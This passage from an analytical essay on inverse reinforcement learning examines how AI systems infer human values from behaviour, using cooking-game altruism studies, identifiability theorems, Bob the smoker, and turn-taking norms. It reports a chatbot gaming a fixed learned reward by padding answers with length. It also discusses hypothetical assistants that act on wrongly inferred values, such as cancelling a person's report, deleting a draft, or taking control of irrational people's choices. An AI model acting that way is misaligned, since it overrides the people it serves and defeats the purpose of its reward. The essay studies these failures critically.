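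The program gained 1 point whenever it had money and lost 1 point whenever its balance fell to zero. Whenever its neighbour had money, it also gained 0.27 points in the Latino version and 0.08 in the White version. The Latino version donated more often. Both versions tended to give more when they had plenty of money and the neighbour had none.

### A rate of helping or a value?

The University of Washington, where most of the team works, reported that each program learned its group's degree of altruism. The sharing ratio supports only the weaker claim that the two reward functions rank the groups in the right order. It compares the rewards along two kinds of path, while the human results are in onions per soup, so it cannot show whether a program matched the 0.24 or the 0.14. A program that always took the action with the higher reward would match neither figure, because it would make the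 same choice each time it faced the same situation, like the machine that returns every wallet. The paper gives no human results for the six new kitchens, so it is unknown whether people would behave there as the reward functions predict.

The donation scenario looks like a harder test, but its main result was close to inevitable. Suppose a program maximises A + wB, where A is the reward from its own finances, B measures how long its neighbour has money, and w is the weight on B. Let A₁ and B₁ be the results of the best policy for a weight w₁, and A₂ and B₂ the results for a larger weight w₂. Each policy is best for its own weight, so

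$$A_1 + w_1B_1 \ge A_2 + w_1B_2 \quad\text{and}\quad A_2 + w_2B_2 \ge A_1 + w_2B_1$$

Adding the two gives (w₂ − w₁)(B₂ − B₁) ≥ 0, so B₂ cannot be smaller than B₁. Once the researchers had entered 0.27 and 0.08, a Latino version that found its best policy had to do at least as much as the White version to make sure its neighbour had money, regardless of how real Latino and White people treat their neighbours.

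To apply what the program learned about onions to money, Oliveira and colleagues decided by hand that "onions in pot" should become "I have the resource" and that "other agent has onion" should become "other agent has the resource". They acknowledge this and list learning general features as future work. They also suggest asking Latino and White participants to play the donation game, and would count a mismatch with the program as a sign that it is culturally misaligned. The results could surprise them, since Maasai men in East Africa play a standard trust game differently when the experimenter presents it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

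It is also unclear what the 0.27 measures. Each training trace stops when the player puts the onion down, so any onion the other chef holds during a trace must have come from an earlier gift or from that chef's own store. The weight may partly reflect when the bot happened to fetch its own onions.

The cultural groups also differed in their share of men, who made up 48 per cent of the Latino participants but only 22 per cent of the White ones. In a supplement to the paper, Oliveira and colleagues report that men shared about 10 per cent more than women in the first round, an effect twice as large as the difference between the cultural groups. If the two effects simply add together, this imbalance accounts for about a third of the gap between 0.24 and 0.14. The cultural difference remained after the researchers controlled for gender, but the program learned from traces that had not been adjusted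 for it, so the reward function it learned for the Latino group partly reflects the higher share of men.

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2023) reported in the preprint *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* that gender, age, race and political orientation together explained only 8 per cent of the variation in sharing, so a reward function fitted to a group's average is a poor guide to most of its members.

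The traces also don't show why anyone shared. The researchers did not ask about beliefs or intentions, and they paid participants for taking part, not for soups, so players who shared gave up only points. One player may have felt sorry for the other chef, another may have thought the kitchen unfair, and a third may have assumed that players were meant to use the bridge.

The third round is the most suggestive part of the study for ethics, but the researchers did not train the programs on it. People who had received help gave more help, which looks like gratitude or a sense of fair exchange. Even with training on this round, the reward function could not have represented a debt of gratitude, because none of the 18 inputs records whether anyone has helped the player before.

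A defender could reply that children also start by absorbing what the people around them do. Andrew Meltzoff, a psychologist on the team, told the University of Washington that children's values are more "caught" than "taught". His colleague Rajesh Rao expects the method to scale up with more, and more varied, data from each culture. More data would help with the narrowness of a single game. But a child who has learned to share onions can usually see for herself that money can be shared too, while a researcher had to supply that connection for the program.

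### Telling kindness apart from taste

A reward for putting onions on a bridge does not distinguish a chef who wants her colleague to do well from a chef who likes putting onions on bridges. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, try to tell them apart. They assume that a person i in a group of n people pursues

$$R_i = r_i + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k \ne i} r_k$$

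Here $r_i$ is the person's reward for herself, and the sum adds up the others' rewards for themselves. The altruism level $\lambda_i$ sets how much the others' average reward counts. At 0 she ignores the others, at 1 she gives their average reward as much weight as her own, and below 0 she gains from their losses.

Watching one group is generally not enough to separate $r_i$ from $\lambda_i$. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that watching each person in two groups can be sufficient if the other members' behaviour differs enough between the groups. For example, a chef who likes handling onions will keep passing them to a new colleague who has no use for them, but a chef who passed them to help will stop.

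One experiment estimated the altruism levels and personal rewards of three simulated chefs who worked in pairs. One chef wanted to deliver soups, one wanted to cook them and one wanted to do both. All three were neutral or slightly spiteful, with altruism levels between −0.25 and 0. On a scale where random guessing scores 1, the error in the estimated altruism levels was 0.076 with data from one pair and 0.008 with the same amount of data spread across all three pairs. The error in the chefs' estimated personal rewards fell from 0.225 to 0.016.

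The researchers then replaced one chef with a simulated AI partner and raised its altruism level. When the AI used the rewards inferred from all three pairs, its colleague benefited almost as much as from a partner given the true rewards. When it used rewards that a rival method had inferred from a single pair, raising the altruism level did not help the colleague and sometimes did harm, because the AI put more effort into things the colleague did not want.

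This is a real advance on a single reward for sharing, although no people took part in the experiment. The model assumes that everyone knows what everyone else wants and is equally altruistic towards all of them, which is untrue of most families and offices. It also treats all help as concern for another person's reward, so it does not account for a chef who dislikes her colleague but passes the onions because she said she would.

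Other researchers divide the reward into several named values. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) supply the names in advance, then infer what each value means in practice and how much weight each agent gives it, in simulations of firefighting and route choice.

### Learning a reward from a chatbot's model answers

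Language models offer a different kind of behaviour to learn from. Developers often begin with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce a set of good answers. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, asked whether their method, PARED, could also use those answers to learn an explicit reward function that people can inspect.

PARED reduces each answer to eight numbers. Two are scores from 1 to 10 that another language model, Gemma 3, gives the answer for helpfulness and harmlessness. One is the answer's length, and the rest measure how much of the answer belongs to each of several topics. A simple statistical classifier learns to tell the model answers from the chatbot's own, using the eight numbers, their squares and their products in pairs. The reward for an answer is the natural logarithm of D, the probability the classifier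 gives it of being a model answer. An answer with D = 0.9 gets a reward of −0.11, and one with D = 0.1 gets −2.30. PARED retrains the classifier on the chatbot's latest answers as the chatbot improves.

The researchers used 4,000 model answers, half written for adults and half for children, and fitted a separate reward function for each audience. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, and had another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compare the trained model's answers with the original's. The win rates below leave out ties.

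| Training after supervised fine-tuning | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| None | 79.0% |
| Maximising the helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 73.8% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 82.0% |
| PARED | 85.8% |

PARED's lead over direct preference optimisation is small enough for the margins of error to overlap. The comparison with the second row is more informative because both methods used the same helpfulness and harmlessness scores. Training only to raise those scores made the fine-tuned model worse. PARED learned from only 500 demonstration answers how to combine the scores with the other features, and this raised the win rate from 57.9 to 65.5 per cent.

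The pattern did not hold when Wiliński and colleagues repeated the experiment with a small Gemma model. PARED raised the win rate from 50.1 to 61.8 per cent, but maximising the two scores raised it to 75.9 per cent.

Because the features have names, the researchers could see how the reward went wrong. In one test they trained the classifier once and then left it fixed. It gave longer answers a higher reward, and the chatbot's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens (words or parts of words), though the model answers averaged 532. By the end, a model answer outscored the chatbot's in only about 8 per cent of pairs, and the win rate was 58.1 per cent. Retraining the classifier during the chatbot's training prevented this. So did removing length from the list of features, which brought the win rate to about 84 per cent whether the classifier was fixed or retrained.

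The choice of features affected the results even when the classifier was repeatedly retrained. Without supervised fine-tuning, PARED won 72.1 per cent of comparisons when the feature list included length and 84.6 per cent when length was left out.

GPT-5.1 wrote the model answers, although the paper's title suggests that humans did. The researchers acknowledge this as a limitation, along with their reliance on a single AI judge. PARED learned how much weight GPT-5.1's answers to a child give to harmlessness, but it relied on Gemma's earlier judgements of which answers were harmful.

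## What behaviour leaves undetermined about a person's values

The advantage of 1.39 for returning a lost wallet and the weight of 0.27 on a neighbour having money in the cooking game were both inferred from behaviour that other reward functions would have explained equally well. The behaviour alone therefore doesn't show that either number measures what people care about. How many other reward functions fit, and how much they disagree, depend on what the analyst knows about how people turn their wants into actions. She may know this exactly, be slightly wrong about it, or not know it at all.

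### If the behavioural model is right

One ambiguity already appeared in the wallet example. An advantage of 1.39 with β = 1 fits the record just as well as an advantage of 0.69 with β = 2, where people choose twice as reliably. This does not matter for one person, because halving every reward leaves the ranking of actions unchanged, but it matters when comparing two people. Suppose two commuters each give up their seat to a stranger 80 times in 100. One may care a great deal but be absent-minded, while the other cares half as much but is twice as reliable. A machine that has to weigh their wishes against each other cannot learn from their behaviour whose wish is stronger.

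Behaviour also leaves open when a reward arrives. On her way to work, Priya can stop at the hospital to see her father. Her discount factor is 0.9, and going straight to work is worth 6 points to her. If she loves seeing him, arriving at the hospital might be worth 9 points and leaving worth nothing. If she goes out of duty, arriving might be worth nothing and leaving worth 10, which counts as 9 because it comes one step later. The visit is worth 9 points in both cases, so she stops either way, and even an endless record of her mornings could not show whether she goes out of love or duty.

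This is an example of *potential shaping*, which changes a reward function R into

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here s′ is the next state, and the potential Φ can be any function that gives each state a number. Entering a state adds γ times its potential, and leaving it one step later subtracts its potential, discounted by another factor of γ, so the two cancel. Along any path, only the potential of the starting state remains, and that is the same whatever the person does. For Priya, a potential of 10 at the hospital and 0 elsewhere turns the duty reward function into the affection one.

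Economists met the same problem. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that two reward functions that produce the same choice probabilities, with the same discount factor and transition probabilities, can differ only by a potential. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to more general sets of states and actions, and adds that the rewards for anything that never happens can take any value. To get a single reward function, an analyst has to restrict its form or fix the potential by convention, as the wallet analyst did when she scored keeping a wallet as 0.

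Skalse and Abate prove that this ambiguity is harmless as long as the machine uses the reward function in the environment where it learned it. If people are Boltzmann-rational, or follow the related maximum causal entropy model, every reward function that fits their behaviour ranks all possible policies in the same order in that environment. Perfectly rational people would reveal less, because their choices show only which actions are best. When people sometimes make mistakes, how often they make each one also shows how much worse that action is.

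The guarantee does not extend to new environments. Suppose a digital assistant plans Priya's mornings with a discount factor of 0.5. If it has learned the affectionate reward function, the visit is still worth 9. If it has learned the dutiful one, the visit is worth only 5, less than the 6 for going straight to work, so the assistant cancels the visit.

A change in the consequences of actions can have the same effect. Suppose a charity passes each donation to a food bank or a hospital with equal probability, and an analyst infers from how often a donor gives that giving is worth 2 points more to her than keeping the money. She may value helping the food bank at 6 and helping the hospital at −2, because she thinks the hospital wastes the money. Or the values may be the other way round, since both average 2. If the charity starts sending everything to the food bank, a machine acting on her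 behalf would keep giving under the first reward function and stop under the second.

Skalse and Abate show that even a small change in the transition probabilities removes the guarantee. Some of the reward functions that fitted the old behaviour will differ in the new environment about as much as two reward functions can. In their example, two reward functions are equivalent on a slippery floor, where a step to the right may also carry the walker diagonally, but on a dry floor one rewards moving right and the other rewards moving left.

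This matters for moral learning because moral questions often arise in new situations. When hospitals first got ventilators, people had to decide when to switch them off, and those who had made the same choices for every earlier patient could still disagree. Researchers wanted machines to learn values instead of habits so that the machines could handle such cases, but the guarantee fails in these cases.

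Watching people in more than one environment can help. Suppose the same donor also gives to a second charity, which passes 80 per cent of donations to the food bank, and giving to it is worth 4.4 points to her. Only values of 6 for the food bank and −2 for the hospital fit both results. But the environments have to differ enough. If the second charity passed on 51 per cent to the food bank, the two explanations would predict values of 2.08 and 1.92, and the analyst would need a great many donations to tell them apart.

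*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that the ambiguity left by a single environment can remain even with unlimited, idealised feedback. But several recent papers show that two sufficiently different environments can be enough. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on these papers with a method for choosing which environments to observe, and gives guarantees on how many demonstrations the method needs. Rawat and Rust cite a 2022 proof that sufficiently varied environments guarantee transfer even if the reward function remains partly undetermined.

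Observing behaviour under varied conditions works well for robots and route planners, whose designers can control those conditions. It is less useful for rare and serious moral choices. An analyst can watch people give to two charities, but she cannot arrange for them to face a dying relative under two sets of conditions. The method also assumes that the analyst has the right behavioural model.

### If the model is slightly wrong

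Skalse and Abate also work out which errors an analyst can safely make. If people are Boltzmann-rational and she has the wrong β, she gets only the scale of the rewards wrong. Under the Boltzmann model, this is the only error she can make and still rank all policies correctly. Even a small error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can cause a very large error in the inferred reward function.

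For example, suppose Priya's true reward function is the dutiful one with 0.9X added to the reward for arriving and X subtracted from the reward for leaving. Her behaviour is the same for every X because her discount factor is 0.9. If the analyst believes it is 0.91, the analyst will look for reward functions that make the visit worth 9 points at that discount factor, but Priya's true one makes it worth 9.1 − 0.01X. If X is 10, the two values match. If X is 1,000, the true reward function appears to make the visit worth −0.9, so the analyst rules it out.

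Rewards of 900 for arriving at a hospital and −990 for leaving it are absurd, and any sensible prior would make them very improbable. But the analyst would then be rejecting them because of what she already believes about people, not because of anything in Priya's behaviour.

These theorems concern the worst case, and the typical case may be better. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) tested many models of human error. Skalse and Abate report that wrong models could cause large errors in the inferred rewards, but that the errors shrank as the models became more accurate.

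But ordinary human failings are much larger than a difference of 0.01 in a discount factor. Suppose Alice has nine days to write a tedious report. The work is worth −2 points to her, and having finished is worth 5. She puts it off for eight days and writes it on the ninth.

An IRL program assumes that Alice is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and does not discount the future. It starts by treating finishing the report as equally likely to be worth 5 points to her or nothing. If it is worth 5, she loses nothing by waiting on any of the first eight days, because she can gain the same 3 points the next day, so the model predicts that she will wait half the time. If it is worth nothing, the model predicts that she will wait 88 per cent of the time. After eight idle days, the odds are 93 to 1 that she does not care about the report, and they fall only to 12 to 1 when she finally writes it. An assistant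 acting on those odds might cancel the report to help her.

*Hyperbolic discounting* explains this better. Under it, a reward or cost that is t days away counts for 1/(1 + kt) of its value, where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1 for Alice, and the reward for finishing arrives the day after she does the work. Working today is then worth −2 + 5/2 = 0.5 points, while working tomorrow is worth −2/2 + 5/3 = 0.67. Every day, it looks slightly better to start tomorrow. On the ninth day she can no longer put it off, so she does the work, because 0.5 points is more than the zero she would get for not doing it.

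A program that allows for hyperbolic discounting can therefore conclude that Alice cares about the report. Many behavioural studies suggest that people discount in roughly this way. But *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that even when the model has the right form of discounting, behaviour does not generally contain enough information to identify the correct optimal policy.

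It may not be clear what "optimal" means when a person's preferences change over time. In one example, joining a gym is worth −1 point, exercising is worth −16 and the benefits are worth 30, with each coming one step after the last. The person discounts each value by dividing it by one plus the number of steps until it arrives. At home, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she joins. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home. An assistant could help her keep to the plan she made at home or respect the choice she makes at the gym. Most IRL methods assume exponential discounting, which is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

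Assuming the wrong bias can also be misleading. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, then loses sleep and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but a program that assumed hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night. Shah and colleagues would not want an assistant to act on that inference by deleting the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

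A model can predict a person's behaviour accurately and still be wrong about their values. If a woman who hates studying does it on 99 evenings to pass an exam on the hundredth day, a model in which she loves studying correctly predicts her behaviour 99 per cent of the time. It goes badly wrong only when circumstances change, for example if the university offers her a pass without the exam.

### If the model is unknown

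The *planner* is the process, including any biases, that turns a person's reward function into a policy. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could learn about someone's reward function without knowing anything about their planner. They assumed that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation the model covers, so more observation cannot help.

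Consider Bob, who has smoked for years. Most people would say that he values his health and that addiction makes him act against it. Call his planner p and his reward function R. Writing π for his policy, the pair explains his behaviour if p(R) = π. Mindermann and Armstrong show that other pairs explain it just as well:

| Pair | What Bob wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|
| (p, R) | Good health, among other things | Fairly sensibly, but addiction makes him smoke |
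| (p_π, 0) | Nothing | He would act in the same way whatever he wanted |
| (p_g, R_π) | To do exactly what he does at each moment | Perfectly |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | To avoid everything he does | He always picks what he wants least |
| (−p, −R) | Bad health, among other things | He mostly works against his own wants, but addiction makes him smoke |

The planner p_π ignores the reward function and always produces the policy π. The greedy planner p_g takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward function R_π gives 1 point to whatever Bob does and 0 to everything else. A minus sign in front of a planner means it treats every reward as its negative, so reversing both the planner and the rewards leaves the behaviour unchanged.

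Mindermann and Armstrong call the three middle pairs degenerate because they take Bob's behaviour and add almost nothing to it. Every reward function is possible, because the planner p_π turns any reward function into Bob's behaviour. The observer cannot solve this problem by watching Bob in other environments, as the analyst did with the two charities, because a planner can be irrational in any way in each environment.

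### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit their data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Any explanation of Bob's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, so none can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The degenerate explanations come close to this minimum, because a programmer could produce each of them by adding a few lines to a program for the behaviour.

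Mindermann and Armstrong argue that the realistic explanation is longer because it also has to state how far each of Bob's choices departs from what he wants. This takes a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's biases would have to include such differences.

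They do not prove this step, and it may be wrong. Perhaps the shortest program that reproduces Bob's behaviour stores what he wants and how addiction interferes with it. The realistic explanation would then be about as simple as the degenerate ones. Even so, simplicity would not favour it over them, or over the reversed explanation, which adds only two minus signs to the program.

The result also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the realistic explanation is a single character long, but they would already have to know that explanation.

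Other measures of simplicity work no better. An appendix to the 2017 preprint of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* shows that counting a program's running time as well as its length makes little difference. It also doesn't help to require only the reward function to be simple, since a reward of zero everywhere is as simple as possible, or only the planner, since the greedy planner takes a few lines of code. Requiring the reward function and planner to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but it would probably admit others that divide the complexity arbitrarily.

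An observer who cannot rule out any reward function also cannot promise to do little harm. *Regret* is the value that a policy loses compared with the best available policy. Mindermann and Armstrong borrow an earlier result which implies that, whatever policy a machine follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the largest possible regret. The reason is that a policy that does well by a reward function R does badly by its opposite:

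$$\text{Reg}(\pi, R) + \text{Reg}(\pi, -R) = \max_{\pi'} V_R^{\pi'} - \min_{\pi'} V_R^{\pi'}$$

In this formula π is the machine's policy, and $V_R^{\pi'}$ is the value of a policy π′ according to R. The right-hand side is the most that any policy could lose under R, so at least one of the two regrets must be half of it or more. Suppose a machine can either bring Bob a cigarette or hide the packet, and one of these is worth 1 point and the other −1. Tossing a coin to decide gives an average of 0, which is 1 point short of the best outcome, and the largest possible shortfall is 2. If the machine's behaviour has to be safe for every reward function that fits, it can do no better than the coin toss.

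The bound describes what an observer cannot exclude. Mindermann and Armstrong agree that no sensible engineer would treat "Bob wants to be ill" as a serious possibility, but they argue that the engineer's confidence must come from something other than Bob's behaviour.

### Normative assumptions

A *normative assumption* is an assumption about what counts as a person's value or mistake. Observation alone cannot supply it. Suppose Bob would keep smoking even if a completely effective treatment for addiction were available. He may value smoking, or he may not value it but be in denial about the risks or convinced that he would only start again. Both explanations can predict what he would do across a wide range of circumstances, so testing him in more of them may not show which is right.

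Most people would still not want an assistant to offer Bob cigarettes at odd moments. They draw on what they know about addiction and on an idea of which desires reflect a person's values. If Bob says he wishes he could stop, they take this as strong evidence of what he values. An IRL program, though, treats the sentence as one more piece of behaviour, like lighting a cigarette. It needs an assumption about whether Bob's words or his actions better reflect his values, and this is a separate question from whether he ought to stop regardless of what he wants.

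The choice of assumption can affect how a machine treats a person. The preprint's appendices consider a machine that can change how a person behaves as well as serve their wishes. If it assumes that Bob values his health and that his smoking is a mistake, it can earn more reward by taking control of his behaviour than by leaving him alone. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude more generally that a robot that best served people's preferences would take control away from irrational people. They acknowledge that their model does not yet include self-determination. A designer who wants to protect Bob's freedom would have to add it as another value, and his smoking alone would not show how much weight to give it.

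The opposite assumption, that every choice is rational, is also dangerous because a machine can make people want something that is easy to provide and then count their new wishes as satisfied. Mindermann and Armstrong suggest that machine learning systems may already do something similar by showing people manipulative adverts and then inferring from their purchases that they like the products.

### Modelling and learning people's mistakes

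Psychologists know a good deal about the mistakes people make, and researchers can build this knowledge into the planner. A known bias sometimes makes inference easier. Chan, Critch and Dragan give the example of a person who could collect either of two rewards but might fall into a hole on the way. A rational person would avoid the hole whichever reward they preferred, so their behaviour would reveal nothing about their preference. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward they want more.

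Recent work models more specific failings. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) deals with biases in what people notice when they plan. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) deals with people who may attend to some features of a task and neglect others when teaching a robot. For example, a woman showing a robot how to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and forget about the laptop underneath. The robot then asks for new demonstrations that focus on the neglected features. The method gives the two sets different reliability for each feature but assumes that both express the same reward function. That assumption is reasonable for coffee and laptops. But drawing someone's attention to a neglected moral consideration may change what they value, and the method would treat that change as the correction of an earlier oversight.

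Most models of bias also assume that a person's policy stays the same over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops this assumption and infers the reward function of someone who is still learning how to get what they want. A new parent's first attempts to calm a baby, for instance, are weaker evidence of the parent's goals than later attempts are. But the model assumes that the parent's goal stays fixed while their skill improves, and moral learning can also change the goal.

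Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so researchers have also tried to learn the planner from data. Shah and colleagues represented it as a neural network and tested this approach on simulated people moving around a grid. Some were short-sighted, some were over- or underconfident, and some discounted hyperbolically. The researchers assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments, but this doesn't rule out the reversed explanation, in which the person is pursuing the opposite of what they want. The researchers therefore added a further assumption in each of two versions. In one, they gave the program the person's true rewards on some tasks, and it learned the planner from those. In the other, they assumed that the person was close to optimal.

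Learning the planner led to better inferences than assuming the wrong bias, but the network's planning errors outweighed that gain, and an exact model with a slightly wrong assumption about rationality did better. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, machines would need both learning and built-in knowledge of human biases.

The practical difficulty has since shrunk. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) treats actions as signs of a person's goals, without assuming that the actions are efficient attempts to achieve them. The method learns from examples of behaviour paired with the correct rewards, without a theory of planning, and comes close to the best possible score on the test that Shah and colleagues devised.

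But someone has to supply the correct rewards. In a simulation, the researchers know them because they wrote them. To label Bob's evening of smoking, someone would have to decide whether he enjoys cigarettes or wants to give up, which is what the program was supposed to find out. The method therefore still depends on a normative assumption, now made in the labels instead of the planner.

### Shared judgements and evidence from inside the mind

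People constantly make such decisions about one another, and they often agree. Nearly everyone who hears about the graduate student will say he or she misjudged the time. Mindermann and Armstrong take this agreement as evidence that people share normative assumptions, since their theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines. They hope that a few simple assumptions of this kind, with enough data, would suffice to infer the rest.

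This is the most promising reply for everyday cases. Designers could ask people directly which actions are mistakes, or use a language model that has learned such judgements from human writing, as PARED used one to score how harmful an answer was. The result would depend on whose judgements were used, and Mindermann and Armstrong list evidence that people's judgements vary. A 1984 study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about gambling, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of the questions can also affect what people say about their values.

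These disagreements are likely to be greatest where ethics is most contested. People who agree about the student may disagree about whether a monk who gives up his family and possessions is pursuing what matters most to him or making a terrible mistake. A machine can settle that by counting opinions only if its designers have already decided that the majority is right.

One could also look at how a person reaches a decision. The preprint gives the example of a poker player who has a very strong hand and stays in the game. She may want the money and have calculated that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win, and have judged from his confident manner that his cards are better. Her action is the same in both cases, although the two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand. If she were a computer program, its code could show whether it estimated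 the odds from the cards or from the opponent's behaviour, and whether it stayed in when it expected to win or to lose.

The theorem concerns only what behaviour reveals, so it doesn't rule out learning a player's values by inspecting the program that chooses her moves. But this works only if the parts of the program mean what their names suggest. A variable called "chance of winning" might represent something else, and the parts of a human brain have no such labels. An observer could instead watch the player in other games, such as one where she can see her opponent's cards, but Mindermann and Armstrong point out that interpreting her behaviour there already requires many normative assumptions.

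### Whether there is a true value to find

Bob may have no settled value about smoking, although all these replies assume that he either really values it or really doesn't. He wants a cigarette, but he also wants to be someone who doesn't want one, and he may think of the second desire as his true self only because he prefers how it looks. On this view, the analyst can't find Bob's true reward function because he doesn't have a single one.

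The doubt is serious, and hyperbolic discounting supports it. The gym member has one plan at home and another at the gym, and nothing in her rewards or her discounting makes either the real one. But giving up on the idea of true values does not remove the need for normative assumptions. Bob's assistant still has to decide whether to buy cigarettes when it does the shopping, and either choice favours one of his desires over the other.

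If Bob has one true value hidden behind his addiction, an analyst needs a better model of addiction to uncover it. If his two desires are equally real, even a perfect model of addiction would not resolve the conflict between them, and to use a reward function she would have to reduce that conflict to a single number for each cigarette.

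## What a single reward function leaves out: history, conflict and structure

Leila and Jonas share a flat and take turns to cook. Suppose an analyst watches them for a year, makes no mistakes about how people choose, and describes each evening only by what is in the kitchen. The kitchen looks the same at six o'clock on Monday and on Tuesday, but it is Leila's turn on only one of those evenings. However long the analyst watches, she will not find a reward function that a machine could use to work out when to cook in Leila's place, because her description leaves out whose turn it is.

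### When the right action depends on the past

Arnold and colleagues made this point with an MDP of three states. They labelled the states only with letters, but the flat has the same structure:

| State | In the flat | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ | Jonas has just cooked | The next evening comes (s₁) |
| s₁ | It is evening and nobody has cooked | Leila cooks (s₂) or leaves it to Jonas (s₀) |
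| s₂ | Leila has just cooked | The next evening comes (s₁) |

Leila must cook on the evening after Jonas cooks, and she must not cook on the evening after she does. Because she follows these two norms, she acts differently in s₁ on alternate evenings.

Let c be the total discounted reward Leila gets from cooking and from the wait that follows, and d the total from leaving it to Jonas and from the wait that follows. Either way, she is back in s₁ two steps later, so the value of s₁ is

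$$V(s_1) = \max(c, d) + \gamma^2 V(s_1)$$

The best policy is to cook every evening if c is larger than d, and never to cook if c is smaller. Taking turns is optimal only if c and d are equal, and then every other policy is optimal too. So no reward function on these three states can make taking turns the only optimal policy for Leila.

Suppose a machine with such a reward function takes Leila's place and cooks each evening with probability q, whatever happened the day before. It breaks a norm whenever it cooks two evenings running or leaves the cooking to Jonas two evenings running. In the long run this happens on a share of evenings equal to

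$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

The machine breaks a norm least often at q = ½, when it does so on half of all evenings on average. At q = 0.8 it breaks one on 68 per cent of evenings, and a machine that always cooks, or never does, breaks one almost every evening. Arnold and colleagues give a failure rate of 50 per cent for every such policy. That is correct if one compares the machine's choices with Leila's own calendar, but the machine's choices also change whose turn it is.

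The analyst can fix this by splitting s₁ in two, according to who cooked yesterday. The new reward function gives 1 point for cooking after Jonas has cooked, 1 point for not cooking after Leila has cooked, and 0 for everything else. Taking turns now earns a point every evening and is the only optimal policy. An IRL program could easily learn this reward function from Leila's behaviour.

### Who decides which history matters

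Arnold and colleagues call this step "moral splitting" and point out that IRL does not perform it, so somebody has to decide what the state should record. Recording everything does not work. If the state included who cooked on each of the last 30 evenings, there would be 2³⁰, or more than a billion, versions of the same evening, and the program could almost never apply what it learned on one evening to another.

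Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, tried to show the problem in a more realistic setting. A robot looks after a sick person and should give care only while the person consents. At each step, the person has a 10 per cent chance of giving consent and a 10 per cent chance of withdrawing it. Otherwise they give no signal, and the robot has to go by the last one. In each of 500 trials, an IRL program learned a policy from 30 correct demonstrations of 30 steps each. Every learned policy was wrong on between 30 and 70 per cent of steps.

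Kasenberg and colleagues attribute this failure to the robot's lack of memory, but their example does not support that. The state also includes whether the robot gave care at the previous step, so a robot could obey every signal and otherwise repeat its previous action. It would then follow the norm perfectly from the first signal onwards.

The program probably failed because the researchers attached rewards only to states. In their environment, the next state depends only on the robot's action and on chance, so an action that is better in one state is better in all of them. The best policy is therefore to always give care or never give it, and either is wrong about half the time. Rewards for combinations of state and action would have allowed the correct policy. The three-state example doesn't depend on this restriction, because it rules out every reward function on its states and actions.

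Kasenberg and colleagues expect defenders of IRL to reply that the designer should add the missing history to the state. They answer that a designer who knows which history will matter for a norm practically knows the norm already. This goes too far, because a designer could record who cooked yesterday without knowing whether the flatmates alternate or each cook for a week at a time, and the flatmates' behaviour would show which. But the answer is a good one when nobody thought to record the relevant fact, such as past favours in the onion-sharing game.

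### Inferring norms in temporal logic

Another possibility is to have a program work out for itself what to remember. Kasenberg and colleagues call their version *norm inference*. Instead of a reward function, the program looks for a rule in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "now and at every later step", X means "at the next step", F means "now or at some later step" and U means "until". If J stands for "Jonas has just cooked" and L for "Leila has just cooked", the rule in the flat is

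$$G(J \rightarrow XX\,L) \;\wedge\; G(L \rightarrow XX\,\neg L)$$

There are two Xs because the evening, when nobody has cooked yet, comes in between.

For each candidate rule, the program builds an automaton, a simple device that reads events in order and stores only what it needs to check the rule. For the rule above, it stores who cooked last. Combining the automaton with the MDP splits the states as the analyst did by hand.

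The program then measures how badly the observed behaviour breaks the rule by counting the fewest steps it would have to delete from the record to make it comply. It subtracts the same measure for random behaviour from this count. Without the subtraction, "Leila cooks or she doesn't" would get a perfect score, because nobody can break it. The program searches for short rules that people follow much more closely than chance would explain.

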